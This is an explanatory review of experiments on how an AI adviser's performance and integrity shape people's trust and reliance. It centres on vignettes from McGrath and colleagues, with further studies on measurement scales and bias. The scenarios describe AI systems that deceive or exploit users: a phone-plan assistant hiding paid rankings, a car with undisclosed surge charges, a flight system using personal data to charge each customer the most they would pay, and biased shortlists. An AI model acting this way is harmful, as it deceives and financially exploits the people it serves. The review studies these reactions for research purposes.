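# How an AI adviser's performance and integrity affect trust and reliance: evidence from simulated advice

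## What the experiments vary and what they measure

Research on trust in AI advice examines how people come to trust software that makes recommendations, and whether they follow its advice. It draws on organisational psychology, engineering studies of autopilots and factory controls, and, more recently, experimental economics. A typical experiment varies one feature of an adviser and compares the reactions of people who used different versions. Experiments often vary performance, meaning how accurately and dependably the system does its task. Others vary integrity, meaning whether the system is honest, fair and consistent, and serves the user's goals rather than a hidden interest.

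*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) gave participants short scenarios about an AI assistant on a comparison website that helps customers choose a phone plan. The assistant may fail on performance, by recommending a plan with poor reception where the customer lives and too little data for the month. Or it may fail on integrity, by putting companies that paid at the top of its list without disclosing the payment and leaving the best plans on the second page. Outside a scenario, a customer who sees only the bill may be unable to tell these failures apart, because a poor matching algorithm and a paid placement would both put an overpriced plan at the top of the list.

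### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The usual terms for these failures come from a theory about managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) seeks to explain why one person trusts another at work, using three characteristics of a trustworthy person. Earlier theorists had named between one and ten. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may still be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the truster believes the other party wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party follows principles the truster finds acceptable.

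Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity requires the truster to find the principles "acceptable", so consistency is not enough. A company that always pursues profit at all costs is consistent, but by their definition it would lack integrity unless the truster shared that principle. Similarly, a phone-plan list that always puts the highest bidder first applies its rule consistently, but customers who learned the rule would object to it.

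A person can have some of the three qualities without the others. A would-be mentor may know the company well and deal honestly with everyone, yet have no particular attachment to the junior colleague who is wondering whether to admit a mistake. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company can ruin a colleague's career. The model also allows for some people being readier than others to trust anyone. It predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a newcomer can see how someone treats other people but has little evidence of that person's goodwill towards them. Most participants in an experiment on AI advice are in this position.

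Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, carried the model over to machines under the headings of performance, process and purpose.

| Between people (Mayer and colleagues) | With machines (Lee and See) | The phone-plan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the automation does | Do the plans it recommends suit the customer? |
| Integrity | Process: how the automation operates | Does it rank plans by fit or by payment? |
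| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers made it | Did the company build it to help customers or to sell placements? |

The translation is inexact because Lee and See define process as the degree to which the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals, which an entirely honest algorithm could fail to do. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) uses the term *process integrity* in much the same sense. Purpose was harder to translate because a machine has no intentions of its own. Lee and See answered that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it anyway as it takes on human traits such as speech.

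Benevolence and integrity are often hard to tell apart in machines. One reason is that benevolence between people involves a personal attachment, and a ranking algorithm has no attachment to its customers. Singh and Mayer, the second of whom helped devise the 1995 model, address this in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* by counting care for "people like me" as benevolence. They concede that this may make the two qualities indistinguishable in some cases, though not in all. In their example of a case where the two differ, a bank's AI favours married mortgage applicants. A married couple who think this is unfair to single people could judge the system benevolent towards them but low in integrity.

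In questionnaires, people mostly rate an AI's benevolence and integrity alike. In *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022), a factor analysis, which groups items that people answer alike, combined benevolence and integrity as "human-like trust" and left competence separate. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also found a single factor for benevolence and integrity, although the item "The AI is deceptive" fell under affective trust. People who answer the two sets of items alike are probably giving one overall verdict on the system's character. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) divides trust in chatbots the same way, into human-like trust (benevolence and integrity) and functionality trust (competence and usefulness).

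Studies also differ in how they separate integrity from performance. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a questionnaire that combines "has integrity", "is truthful" and "has goodwill" into a single moral trust score and counts "is consistent" towards performance trust. Mayer and colleagues, however, treated the consistency of someone's past actions as evidence of integrity. An assistant that gives different answers to the same question could therefore score lower on either performance or integrity, depending on the questionnaire. McGrath and colleagues define integrity broadly, as operating fairly and in accordance with the user's goals, which includes much of what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence.

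Some philosophers think people can rely on software, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, because real trust requires someone capable of goodwill or commitment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accept that this may be right but reply that people still judge machines' motives. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

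### Trust, intention and reliance

Researchers have used the word "trust" when a customer says that she trusts the phone assistant, when she says that she would take the plan at the top of its list, and when she signs the contract. The evidence is much easier to interpret if "trust" refers only to the first.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They place it in a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour (in this case, reliance) if circumstances allow. McGrath and colleagues had participants rate trust separately from the statement "I would follow the system's recommendation", which expresses a behavioural intention.

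Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system they don't much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite their reservations about the system. Reliance also depends on the stakes. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against perceived risk and acts only if trust is greater, so the same customer might accept an assistant's recommendation of a one-month contract but reject a two-year one.

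Researchers use the word "trust" in different ways. Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable, and Singh and Mayer call it a behavioural intention. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance itself, and notes that researchers rarely observe trust directly in these experiments, but infer it from behaviour such as taking advice, delegating a decision or paying for a service. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), by contrast, treats a user's intention to return to an expert as an outcome distinct from trust. These distinctions matter because the measures can give different results. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI adviser, but neither adviser changed what they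 did when their choices carried a reward.

To measure reliance, researchers commonly have a participant answer a question, show the adviser's answer, and let the participant answer again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential procedure of this kind. When the answers are numbers, the shift can be expressed as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

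Suppose a customer guesses that she uses 40 gigabytes of data a month. The assistant estimates 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 gigabytes between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The weight is 0 for a customer who ignores the advice, 1 for one who adopts it fully, and negative for one who moves away from it. It is undefined when the advice matches the first guess and erratic when the two are close. For example, a customer who starts at 40, hears 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3.

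The weight of advice also does not depend on who was right. If her bills showed that her real usage was 42 gigabytes, our customer's shift from 40 to 50 raised her error from 2 gigabytes to 8. If her real usage was 55, the same shift cut her error from 15 to 5. This is why there is a separate concept of appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis add that people who accept everything from a very accurate system will do well on the task without showing that they can tell good advice from bad. Hidden sponsorship makes appropriate reliance even harder to judge, because the sponsor's plan will sometimes be the best one on offer.

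### How an experiment isolates one feature

Random assignment determines by chance which version of the adviser each participant sees, so the groups differ only in that version, apart from chance differences. Without it, a comparison could reveal little about the adviser's effect. For example, customers who choose a website full of sponsored listings may differ in income or patience from those who avoid it, so comparing them would reveal little about sponsorship. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Showing everyone both would require fewer people, but the contrast would reveal what the researchers were studying.

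The manipulation is the feature that experimenters vary, and a manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants noticed it. McGrath and colleagues ran a pilot study to confirm that readers perceived the intended differences in performance and integrity. Good checks also test for spillover, where the manipulation changes a belief it wasn't meant to change. For example, a reader who learns that the assistant hid its sponsors may conclude that it is also bad at finding plans, and then either belief could cause a drop in trust. Separate ratings of each belief help detect this. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) includes the item "This AI assistant is honest" and other items about the assistant's expertise and knowledge.

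Researchers usually report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's average, and pooling combines the two groups' standard deviations into one. Among readers of the phone-plan story, those who learned the assistant had performed well gave it an average trust score of 5.03 out of 7, and those who learned it had performed badly gave it 3.38. The standard deviations were 0.87 and 0.85, which pool to about 0.86. Dividing the 1.65-point gap by 0.86 gives a d of 1.9.

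By the usual rule of thumb, a d above 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.9 means the average reader of the favourable story trusted the assistant more than about 97 per cent of readers of the other story did. But d depends as much on the spread of individual scores as on the gap between the two averages. If individual scores had varied twice as widely, the same 1.65-point gap would have given a d of just under 1.

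### Three ways to manipulate a system

The simplest method is to describe the adviser's past conduct, usually in a vignette, a short written scenario that involves no real system. Everyone receives the same facts, including ones a real customer might never discover, such as that someone paid for the top place on the list. Descriptions can also accompany a working system. Liu and colleagues had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese, though both versions ran on GPT-4o. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust before the conversation began but did not change ratings of the system's functionality. It made no detectable difference to how far people's opinions moved. The study varied nationality rather than honesty, and changing one's mind in a debate differs from choosing a phone plan, but the results are a reason not to treat a trust score as a measure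 of influence.

Researchers can instead let people experience the adviser over a series of tasks that reveal its successes and mistakes. Engineers have long done this with what Lee and See call microworlds, simplified working versions of a real system. In one, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller. Such experience teaches people about performance fairly directly, because they see the results, but they have to infer motives. Mayer and colleagues observed that a manager whose employee does badly may attribute this to a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity. A participant who receives three poor recommendations in a row could likewise attribute them to any of the three.

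The remaining option is to change the adviser's conduct without telling participants, for instance by instructing a live chatbot to favour sponsored products. This comes closest to the situation of the customer on the comparison site, and it changes what the measurements mean. The share of participants who miss the manipulation, which is a nuisance to researchers in a vignette study, becomes one of the main results, and a high trust score may mean only that participants didn't notice the bias. Covert designs also raise an ethical problem, because experimental economists expect one another not to deceive participants, and a chatbot with a concealed sponsor comes close to doing so. Irlenbusch applied this standard when choosing studies from neighbouring fields.

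## Scenario experiments on performance and integrity

McGrath and colleagues wrote the phone-plan story to test whether the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) still works. Researchers often use this 12-statement questionnaire to measure trust in AI, but Jian and colleagues published it in 2000, long before chatbots gave shopping advice. McGrath and colleagues needed AI systems that deserved different amounts of trust, so they invented them. Their results also give unusually direct evidence of how poor performance and poor integrity affect trust when people know exactly what went wrong.

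Participants rate each TIAS statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the negative ones so that a high average across all 12 means high trust.

### What participants read

Each story gave the reader a decision to make and one earlier experience of the system. Only the earlier experience differed between groups.

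In the car story, the reader is late for an important job interview, can't use their normal transport, and can take a self-driving car they have ridden in once before. In the good-performance version, that earlier ride was safe and on time. In the poor-performance version, the car turned sharply, stopped suddenly a few times, and dropped its passenger off three blocks from the destination, ten minutes late. The integrity versions were about the fare. In one, the car quoted a price, used less fuel than planned and refunded the saving. In the other, the passenger paid triple the quoted price because of a surge charge nobody had mentioned.

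The phone-plan story has the same structure. The reader once used the comparison site to find a six-month contract and now wants a longer one. In the bad versions, readers learned about either the unsuitable plan or the undisclosed payments. In the good versions, they learned either that they had been happy with the top plan, or that sponsorship had not affected the list and the best match had come first.

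McGrath and colleagues used a medical app scenario to test performance only. In the scenario, the reader wakes up in a hotel abroad with a fever, a rash and stomach pain, and can't reach their usual doctor. They have used the app once before, for dizziness and a headache. That time, the app either diagnosed an ear infection and directed them to the right medicine, or diagnosed a broken leg and recommended shoulder surgery.

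To test integrity, the researchers replaced the medical app with a flight-booking system, which allowed a more realistic breach. In the scenario, the reader had used the system before, found the price just within budget, and later discovered how its AI set fares. In the good version, the AI compared airlines so that the customer paid the lowest possible price. In the bad version, it used the customer's internet, spending and social media history to predict the most they would pay, then offered tickets only at that price.

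Eighty US residents from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, tested the stories in a pilot. Each rated three of the systems for risk, performance and fairness on sliders from 0 to 100. The pilot asked about risk because people don't need to trust a system when nothing can go wrong, and the average risk rating was above 50 for every system. Participants also noticed the intended differences between versions. The phone-plan assistant's performance rating was 24.5 in the bad performance story and 80.6 in the good one, and its fairness rating was 16.5 in the bad integrity story and 73.3 in the good one. The pilot's tables give performance ratings only for the performance stories and fairness ratings only for the integrity stories, so they don't show how far a story about one quality changed beliefs about the other.

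In January 2023, McGrath and colleagues recruited two new samples of 270 US participants from Prolific. One sample read the performance stories and the other the integrity stories, with about 45 people per version. Participants first answered questions about how readily they trust people and machines in general. They then read one story, completed the TIAS, and rated three statements about whether they would follow the system's recommendation.

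### Effects on trust and intention

Both kinds of failure lowered trust and behavioural intention in every story. McGrath and colleagues reported effect sizes only for trust, but those for intention can be calculated from their published means and standard deviations.

| System | Feature varied | Trust: bad version, good version | Effect on trust (d) | Intention: bad version, good version | Effect on intention (d) |
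|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Performance | 2.95, 4.55 | 1.6 | 2.90, 4.23 | 0.8 |
| Phone-plan assistant | Performance | 3.38, 5.03 | 1.9 | 2.82, 5.04 | 1.6 |
| Medical app | Performance | 2.66, 4.66 | 1.9 | 2.10, 5.21 | 2.5 |
| Self-driving car | Integrity | 3.03, 4.78 | 1.61 | 3.42, 5.04 | 1.0 |
| Phone-plan assistant | Integrity | 2.83, 5.09 | 2.48 | 2.92, 5.22 | 1.8 |
| Flight booking | Integrity | 3.18, 4.83 | 1.5 | 2.93, 5.44 | 1.7 |

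These are very large effects for psychology. In every row, one paragraph about a past experience moved average trust from below the scale's midpoint of 4 to above it. Trust was still moderate at best, since no system averaged more than 5.09.

Failures didn't always affect trust and intention to the same degree. The car's bad driving reduced trust about as much as its overcharging did, and nearly as much as the other systems' failures did, but its effect on intention was only about half as large. This is mostly because people who read about the good ride had an average intention of 4.23, barely above the midpoint, and their answers varied more than those of any other group. Some of them probably don't want to ride in a self-driving car at all, and reading about one smooth trip wouldn't change that. The medical app had the opposite pattern. Readers of the broken-leg version gave the lowest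 intention ratings in either study, which is unsurprising because the diagnosis was absurd.

Other researchers have found performance effects of a similar size using video. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 US participants from Prolific two short recordings, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers to simple questions, for example that the sky is brown and that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

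Scharowski and colleagues also used the TIAS, under another name, but scored its positive and negative statements separately. On the positive statements, the chatbot averaged 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it didn't. The corresponding averages for the car were 4.10 and 2.06. Based on the published standard deviations, these differences equal a d of about 2.0 for the chatbot and 1.6 for the car. Each video received more than 700 ratings, so chance is a much smaller concern than with groups of 45. The study also suggests that the effects don't depend on McGrath and colleagues' wording. But participants still watched someone else's interaction, and the study varied only performance.

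### Does integrity matter more than performance?

The phone-plan results don't support the conclusion that customers mind dishonesty more than incompetence. Integrity did have a larger effect than performance on both trust (d = 2.48 against 1.9) and intention (d = 1.8 against 1.6), but several problems prevent that inference.

The difference between the two effects on intention comes partly from how d is calculated. Good performance raised average intention by 2.22 points and good integrity raised it by 2.30. The d values are further apart because answers varied less among people who read about the unsponsored list (SD = 0.91) than among people who read that the top plan had suited them (SD = 1.15).

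Sampling error is another problem. With groups of about 45, a d of around 2 has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly ±0.5. The gap between the two effects on trust is about as large as that margin, and the gap for intention is much smaller.

Even with thousands of participants, the comparison would have a more basic weakness, because different people read the performance and integrity stories, and the stories described different harms. McGrath and colleagues could have made the performance failure worse by leaving the customer with no reception, or the integrity failure milder by making the sponsored plan only slightly more expensive. There is no common unit for comparing poor reception with an undisclosed payment. The pilot offers some reassurance, because the good and bad phone-plan versions differed by about 56 points on the performance slider and 57 on the fairness slider, but the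 two sliders still measure different things.

The other stories do not consistently show a larger effect for integrity either. In the car story, performance and integrity had almost the same effect on trust. The smallest effect on trust in either study came from an integrity failure, the flight-booking system's use of personal data to set fares.

McGrath and colleagues' own follow-up gives the clearest reason for caution. In October 2023 they gave the phone-plan stories to new US participants from Prolific, 182 for performance and 180 for integrity. About half of each sample rated the assistant on the full TIAS, and the rest used a new three-item version, the S-TIAS.

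| Phone-plan assistant | Effect of performance on trust (d) | Effect of integrity on trust (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIAS, January 2023 | 1.9 | 2.48 |
| Full TIAS, October 2023 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| S-TIAS, October 2023 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

When the integrity study was repeated with new readers, its effect was about 0.7 smaller, a drop larger than the original gap between integrity and performance. On the short scale, performance had the larger effect. Together, the four studies show that both kinds of failure severely damage trust, but they don't reliably show which does more damage.

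Social psychologist Fanny Lalot reached a compatible result with a different design. She showed participants sample conversations with an invented chatbot, Conversea, and asked them to imagine using it. Competence and integrity were especially important to trust, according to the University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots what influences trust*.

A fairer comparison would vary both qualities within the same sample. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, did something close to this with 400 US adults, who played a game for real money. Each participant received ten tokens, worth a penny each, and could send any number of them to another player. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, and the other player then decided how much to give back. Sending more tokens could therefore bring a larger return, but it also risked a larger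 loss if the other player was selfish.

Participants first read a short description of the other player, who was introduced as either a human or an AI agent. It described the player as either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who wants what's best for themselves, and rated their skill at the game as 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10. Psychologists use the term warmth for wanting what is best for someone else. Warmth resembles what Mayer and colleagues called benevolence, and it covers the part of integrity that concerns whose interests an adviser serves.

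Warmth mattered much more than skill. Participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to players who wanted the best for them and 4.16 to players who didn't (d ≈ 0.65). They sent 5.56 to skilled players and 4.89 to unskilled ones (d ≈ 0.2). The effect of warmth was larger for AI players, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected skill to matter more when the other player was an AI. Participants sent well-meaning humans and well-meaning AI agents almost exactly the same amount, but they sent self-interested humans 4.85 tokens and self-interested AI agents only 3.47.

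The skill rating changed how competent the player seemed by 2.62 points on a seven-point scale, while the statement about motives changed how friendly and trustworthy the player seemed by 1.90 points. So a weaker manipulation doesn't explain why skill had the weaker effect.

The game itself explains the result better. The sender needs a player who is willing to give money back, which takes little skill, and might even want to avoid a highly skilled opponent. Choosing a phone plan is different, because an assistant that puts the customer's interests first is of little help if it can't match a plan to her usage. The result is good evidence that people respond strongly to an AI's stated motives when they have something to lose, but it can't show how customers would weigh motives against accuracy when they need both.

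People also find it hard to judge the two qualities separately. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, people saw a more accurate fact-checking system as less biased. They also saw a system with 97 per cent accuracy as less biased when its description added that it was industry-leading. Both effects were small, but in each case information about performance affected how fair the system seemed.

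### How a three-item scale without integrity questions detects dishonesty

Answering 12 questions interrupts a task, so researchers who want to track trust during it need a shorter scale. McGrath and colleagues built the S-TIAS from the answers they had collected in January. For each of the 12 statements, they checked how closely people's ratings matched their ratings of the rest of the scale and their intention to follow the system. They also used two measures to calculate how consistent the scale remained without that statement. The three statements that most often ranked among the best were about confidence in the assistant, its reliability, and whether the participant could trust it.

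None of these is about honesty. "The system has integrity" and the statements about deception and underhanded behaviour are not on the list. McGrath and colleagues suggest that performance may therefore matter most to people's trust in AI.

A simpler explanation is that the procedure favoured general statements. To score well in both January studies, a statement had to suit readers who had learned about incompetence as well as readers who had learned about dishonesty. "I can trust the system" fits both cases. Its correlation with the rest of the scale was 0.91 for the medical app, where only performance varied, and 0.89 for flight booking, where only integrity varied. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means there is no relationship.) "The system is deceptive" also reached 0.89 for flight booking, but only 0.62 for the medical app. This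 makes sense, because an app that recommends shoulder surgery for dizziness is easier to call useless than deceptive.

"The system has integrity" is a less clear case. Its correlation was a moderate 0.72 for both the phone-plan assistant and flight booking in the integrity study, perhaps because the phrase sounds odd when applied to software. But of the three retained statements, only the one about reliability is specifically about performance. The other two measure an overall judgment.

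That is also why the short scale detects integrity failures. A customer who learns that companies paid for the top places can express disapproval without a question about honesty, by saying that she has no confidence in the assistant and can't trust it. In the October integrity study, S-TIAS scores averaged 2.92 for the assistant with hidden sponsors and 5.30 for the honest one.

A low S-TIAS score doesn't show why customers distrust an assistant. The assistant that recommended an unsuitable plan scored 2.66, close to the 2.92 of the assistant that hid its sponsors. A company that monitored its assistant with these three questions would notice that customers had lost trust, but it would need to ask other questions to find out whether to fix the matching algorithm or stop selling placements.

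Researchers disagree about whether the longer scale should give one score or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70 between the positive and negative halves of the scale, and a model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted their data better than a model with one. They advise reporting two scores and not combining them. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of statements in their data but kept a single average because answers to all 12 statements were highly consistent.

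This matters for integrity because the statements about deception, underhanded behaviour and suspicion are all in the distrust half, while all three S-TIAS statements come from the trust half. The short scale therefore can't distinguish people who actively suspect a system from people who have little trust in it only because they know nothing about it. However, Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer negatively worded statements differently just because of the wording, which could produce two groups of answers even if trust and distrust were a single attitude.

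A separate distrust score wouldn't isolate dishonesty either. The chatbot in Scharowski and colleagues' video made obvious mistakes and had no apparent motive to mislead, yet its distrust score was 4.81, compared with 2.31 for the version that answered correctly. Some viewers may have taken the wrong answers for deception, or they may just have been wary of a chatbot that got such easy questions wrong, since the distrust half also includes statements about wariness and harm.

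### General readiness to trust

McGrath and colleagues separately measured participants' general readiness to trust people and to trust machines. General trust in machines predicted trust in the particular system, but mainly when the system had performed well. Among readers of the good-performance stories, the correlations were 0.67 for the car, 0.41 for the phone-plan assistant and 0.53 for the medical app. Among readers of the poor-performance stories, they were 0.15, 0.13 and −0.09, none distinguishable from zero.

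The integrity study found a similar but less consistent pattern. For the car, the correlation was 0.59 in the honest version and 0.14 in the dishonest one. But for flight booking it was about 0.45 in both, so people who generally trust machines still trusted the system more than other readers did after learning that it used their personal data against them. In the October studies, the correlation was again higher for the well-behaved assistant on both scales.

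McGrath and colleagues suggest that rigid expectations may explain why general trust stops mattering after a failure. Some people expect machines to work almost perfectly and reject them completely when they don't, and that attitude could override a more general fondness for technology. Possibly, a bad experience simply leaves less room for interpretation. One good ride is compatible with both optimism and doubt about self-driving cars, so readers' existing attitudes affect how they judge it. After a ride that ended late and in the wrong place, optimists and sceptics have the same obvious reason to be dissatisfied. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

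Trust in other people rarely predicted trust in AI. In the performance studies, it was not reliably related to trust in any of the systems. In the January integrity study, it correlated modestly with trust in the honest phone-plan assistant (0.30) and the honest flight-booking system (0.35), but the phone-plan correlation didn't recur in October. This is a reason to be careful about applying findings on trust between people to AI, even though the terms ability, benevolence and integrity are useful for both.

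### Labels without conduct

The system takes some action in all of McGrath and colleagues' stories. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) changed only how a system was described, to find out whether philosophers' distinction between trusting a machine and merely relying on it affects how people judge one.

Dorsch and Deroy analysed responses from 478 people recruited online in June 2024. About half read a short definition of trustworthy AI, and the others read a definition of reliable AI. Everyone then read three stories about AI that helps drivers with planning, parking and steering. The stories differed only in using the word "trustworthy" for one group and "reliable" for the other. After each story, participants rated how much they would blame the AI or hold it accountable, and how confident they would be driving or learning to drive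 with it.

The label made no detectable difference to any of these judgements. On a five-point scale, average confidence in driving with the system was 3.42 with the "trustworthy" label and 3.50 with the "reliable" one, and the averages for blame were 3.50 and 3.52. The label also didn't affect people's intention to use such technology or their view of its competence.

On two of the eight more general questions, people who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree: that it would be easy to learn to use, and that automotive AI cares about people's well-being. The ease-of-use result only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and with eight questions one such result could easily arise by chance. The well-being result is firmer, but it may reflect the definition more than the label. That group had just read that trustworthy AI should care about ethical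 norms, so some of them may have repeated what they had read. Agreement that the AI doesn't abuse its advantage over users, which is closer to integrity, did not differ between the groups.

Dorsch and Deroy's results suggest that a company gains little by choosing the warmer of two favourable adjectives to describe its AI. The differences they found are tiny and McGrath and colleagues' are very large, but this contrast doesn't show that people ignore what they read about an AI's character and respond only to its conduct. "Trustworthy" and "reliable" are both compliments, and no group read that the AI was untrustworthy. Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants changed what they did with their money because of a single line about the other player's motives.

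### Unfair and biased systems

The dishonest assistant and the overcharging car both harm the reader, so readers could lose trust in them because of that harm as much as because of their bad principles. Scenarios about bias can separate these explanations, because a biased system treats some of its users better than it should.

*Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) describes a user study of an application that aimed to persuade people to make better financial decisions. When the application had a gender bias, participants trusted it less and were less willing to use it. Those who benefited from the bias lost as much trust as those it disadvantaged, much like the married couple in Singh and Mayer's example who object to a bank's preference for married applicants. Self-interest can't easily explain why the favoured users lost trust. They may have objected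 on principle, or they may have wondered what else was wrong with an application that treated men and women differently for no good reason.

Reactions to unfairness can also extend to the organisation that uses the system. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson surveyed 1,460 American adults about automated decisions in child welfare and criminal justice. People judged the government substantially more harshly when its system was unfair or lacked transparency, across political ideologies and in both policy areas. The survey measured opinions of government, so it provides no direct evidence of whether people would follow the system's advice.

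*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, on decisions about hiring and bonus payments. The decision support came from a human, an automated system or a combination of the two, and one group received a possibly biased preselection made up mostly of men. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than the alternatives, but their perception of the possible bias didn't differ by source.

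An earlier hiring experiment, which Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite, did find that biased shortlists reduced trust in a human colleague more than trust in an automated system. Participants judged twelve shortlists in a row, and in rounds five to eight the candidates were mostly men. They may have reacted less strongly to the system because people see discrimination by a human as intentional. They also trusted the human more at the start, so that trust had further to fall.

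Participants accepted the human's and the system's shortlists at similar rates. Before the biased rounds, they accepted 73 per cent of the human's shortlists and 69 per cent of the system's. During those rounds, they accepted 27 and 28 per cent. The final sample was small, with 121 people, mostly psychology students in Germany. It also excluded anyone who didn't remember seeing the mostly male shortlists, and these are the people a biased system would be most likely to mislead. The instructions named diversity as one of the company's goals, so participants had a reason to reject a mostly male shortlist as poor work even if they weren't concerned about fairness.

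## What the scenario results leave uncertain

In McGrath and colleagues' stories about dishonest AI systems, dishonesty usually comes with a bad result. The phone-plan assistant hides its sponsors, and the customer buys a more expensive plan than she needed. The car conceals a surge charge, and the passenger pays three times the quoted price. A reader may then report low trust because they object to the concealment, think the system is bad at its job, or just resent the cost.

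### Dishonesty that also costs money

The favourable stories have a similar problem, because the honest assistant is also competent. Readers of both good phone-plan stories learned that the assistant had shown them the best plans, and the integrity version mainly added that sponsorship had played no part. The two groups gave almost the same average trust ratings, 5.03 and 5.09. They came from separate samples, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the assurance about sponsorship raised trust any further than showing the best plans did.

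The flight-booking story comes closest to separating performance from integrity. In both versions the earlier price was just within budget, and the versions differ only in what the reader later learns about how the AI set it. If the losses in the other stories caused much of the distrust, this story should have the smallest effect on trust, and it does (d = 1.5, compared with 1.61 for the car story and 2.48 for the phone-plan story).

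That is weak evidence, though. The outcomes aren't quite equal, because a reader who learns that the AI charges each customer the most they would pay can work out that she probably overpaid. The manipulation also seems to have been weaker for flight booking. In the pilot study, the good and bad versions differed by 48 points on the 100-point fairness slider, compared with 56 for the car and 57 for the phone-plan assistant. Ratings of the bad version varied widely, so some people apparently see little wrong with personalised prices. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the phone-plan study in October, its effect fell to 1.8, which is within sampling error of 1.5.

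The pattern is different for behavioural intention, where the flight-booking versions differed by 2.51 points, more than the phone-plan versions (2.30) or the car versions (1.62). So the flight-booking story, which had no obvious loss, put readers off using the system at least as much as the two stories that did. But it was also the only story that involved the use of private data, which may have been what put readers off. A visible loss doesn't seem necessary for a large effect, but we can't tell from these studies how much it adds.

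### Information equivalence

Political scientists have a name for the underlying problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that changing one stated fact in a scenario usually changes what readers assume about other facts. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave each reader with the same beliefs about all the background features of the scenario. In symbols:

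B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every reader i

Z is the version that the reader sees (for example, 1 for the honest assistant and 0 for the dishonest one), and B_i is what reader i believes about the background after reading it. Random assignment doesn't guarantee that B_i is the same for both versions, because a sentence can change two beliefs at once.

Dafoe and colleagues had 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked them about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the scenario, that one difference shifted beliefs about all ten. Readers thought the democracy was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be an American ally. If they were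 less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could be the reason.

These readers were reasonable, because democracies do tend to be richer. Dafoe and colleagues argue that people fill in a scenario's missing details based on what usually goes together in the world. Someone who reads that a comparison site secretly sold its top places could likewise infer that its matching is poor, its customer service is bad and its prices are out of date.

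The phone-plan integrity stories moved average trust by 2.26 points and the performance stories moved it by 1.65, but part of the integrity effect may have come from changed beliefs about performance. If the integrity stories changed those beliefs half as much as the performance stories did, and the effects add up, about 0.8 of the 2.26 points would come from beliefs about performance and about 1.4 from integrity. If they changed those beliefs equally, only about 0.6 would come from integrity, and performance would look like the more important quality.

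Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A company that wants to know how a newspaper story about its hidden sponsors would affect customers' trust can use the full 2.26 points, because newspaper readers would draw the same inferences. So can someone who wants the total effect of selling placements, since a list sorted by payment really will suit customers less well. The inferences are a problem for anyone who wants to know how much people care about honesty itself, which is the question behind any comparison of integrity with performance.

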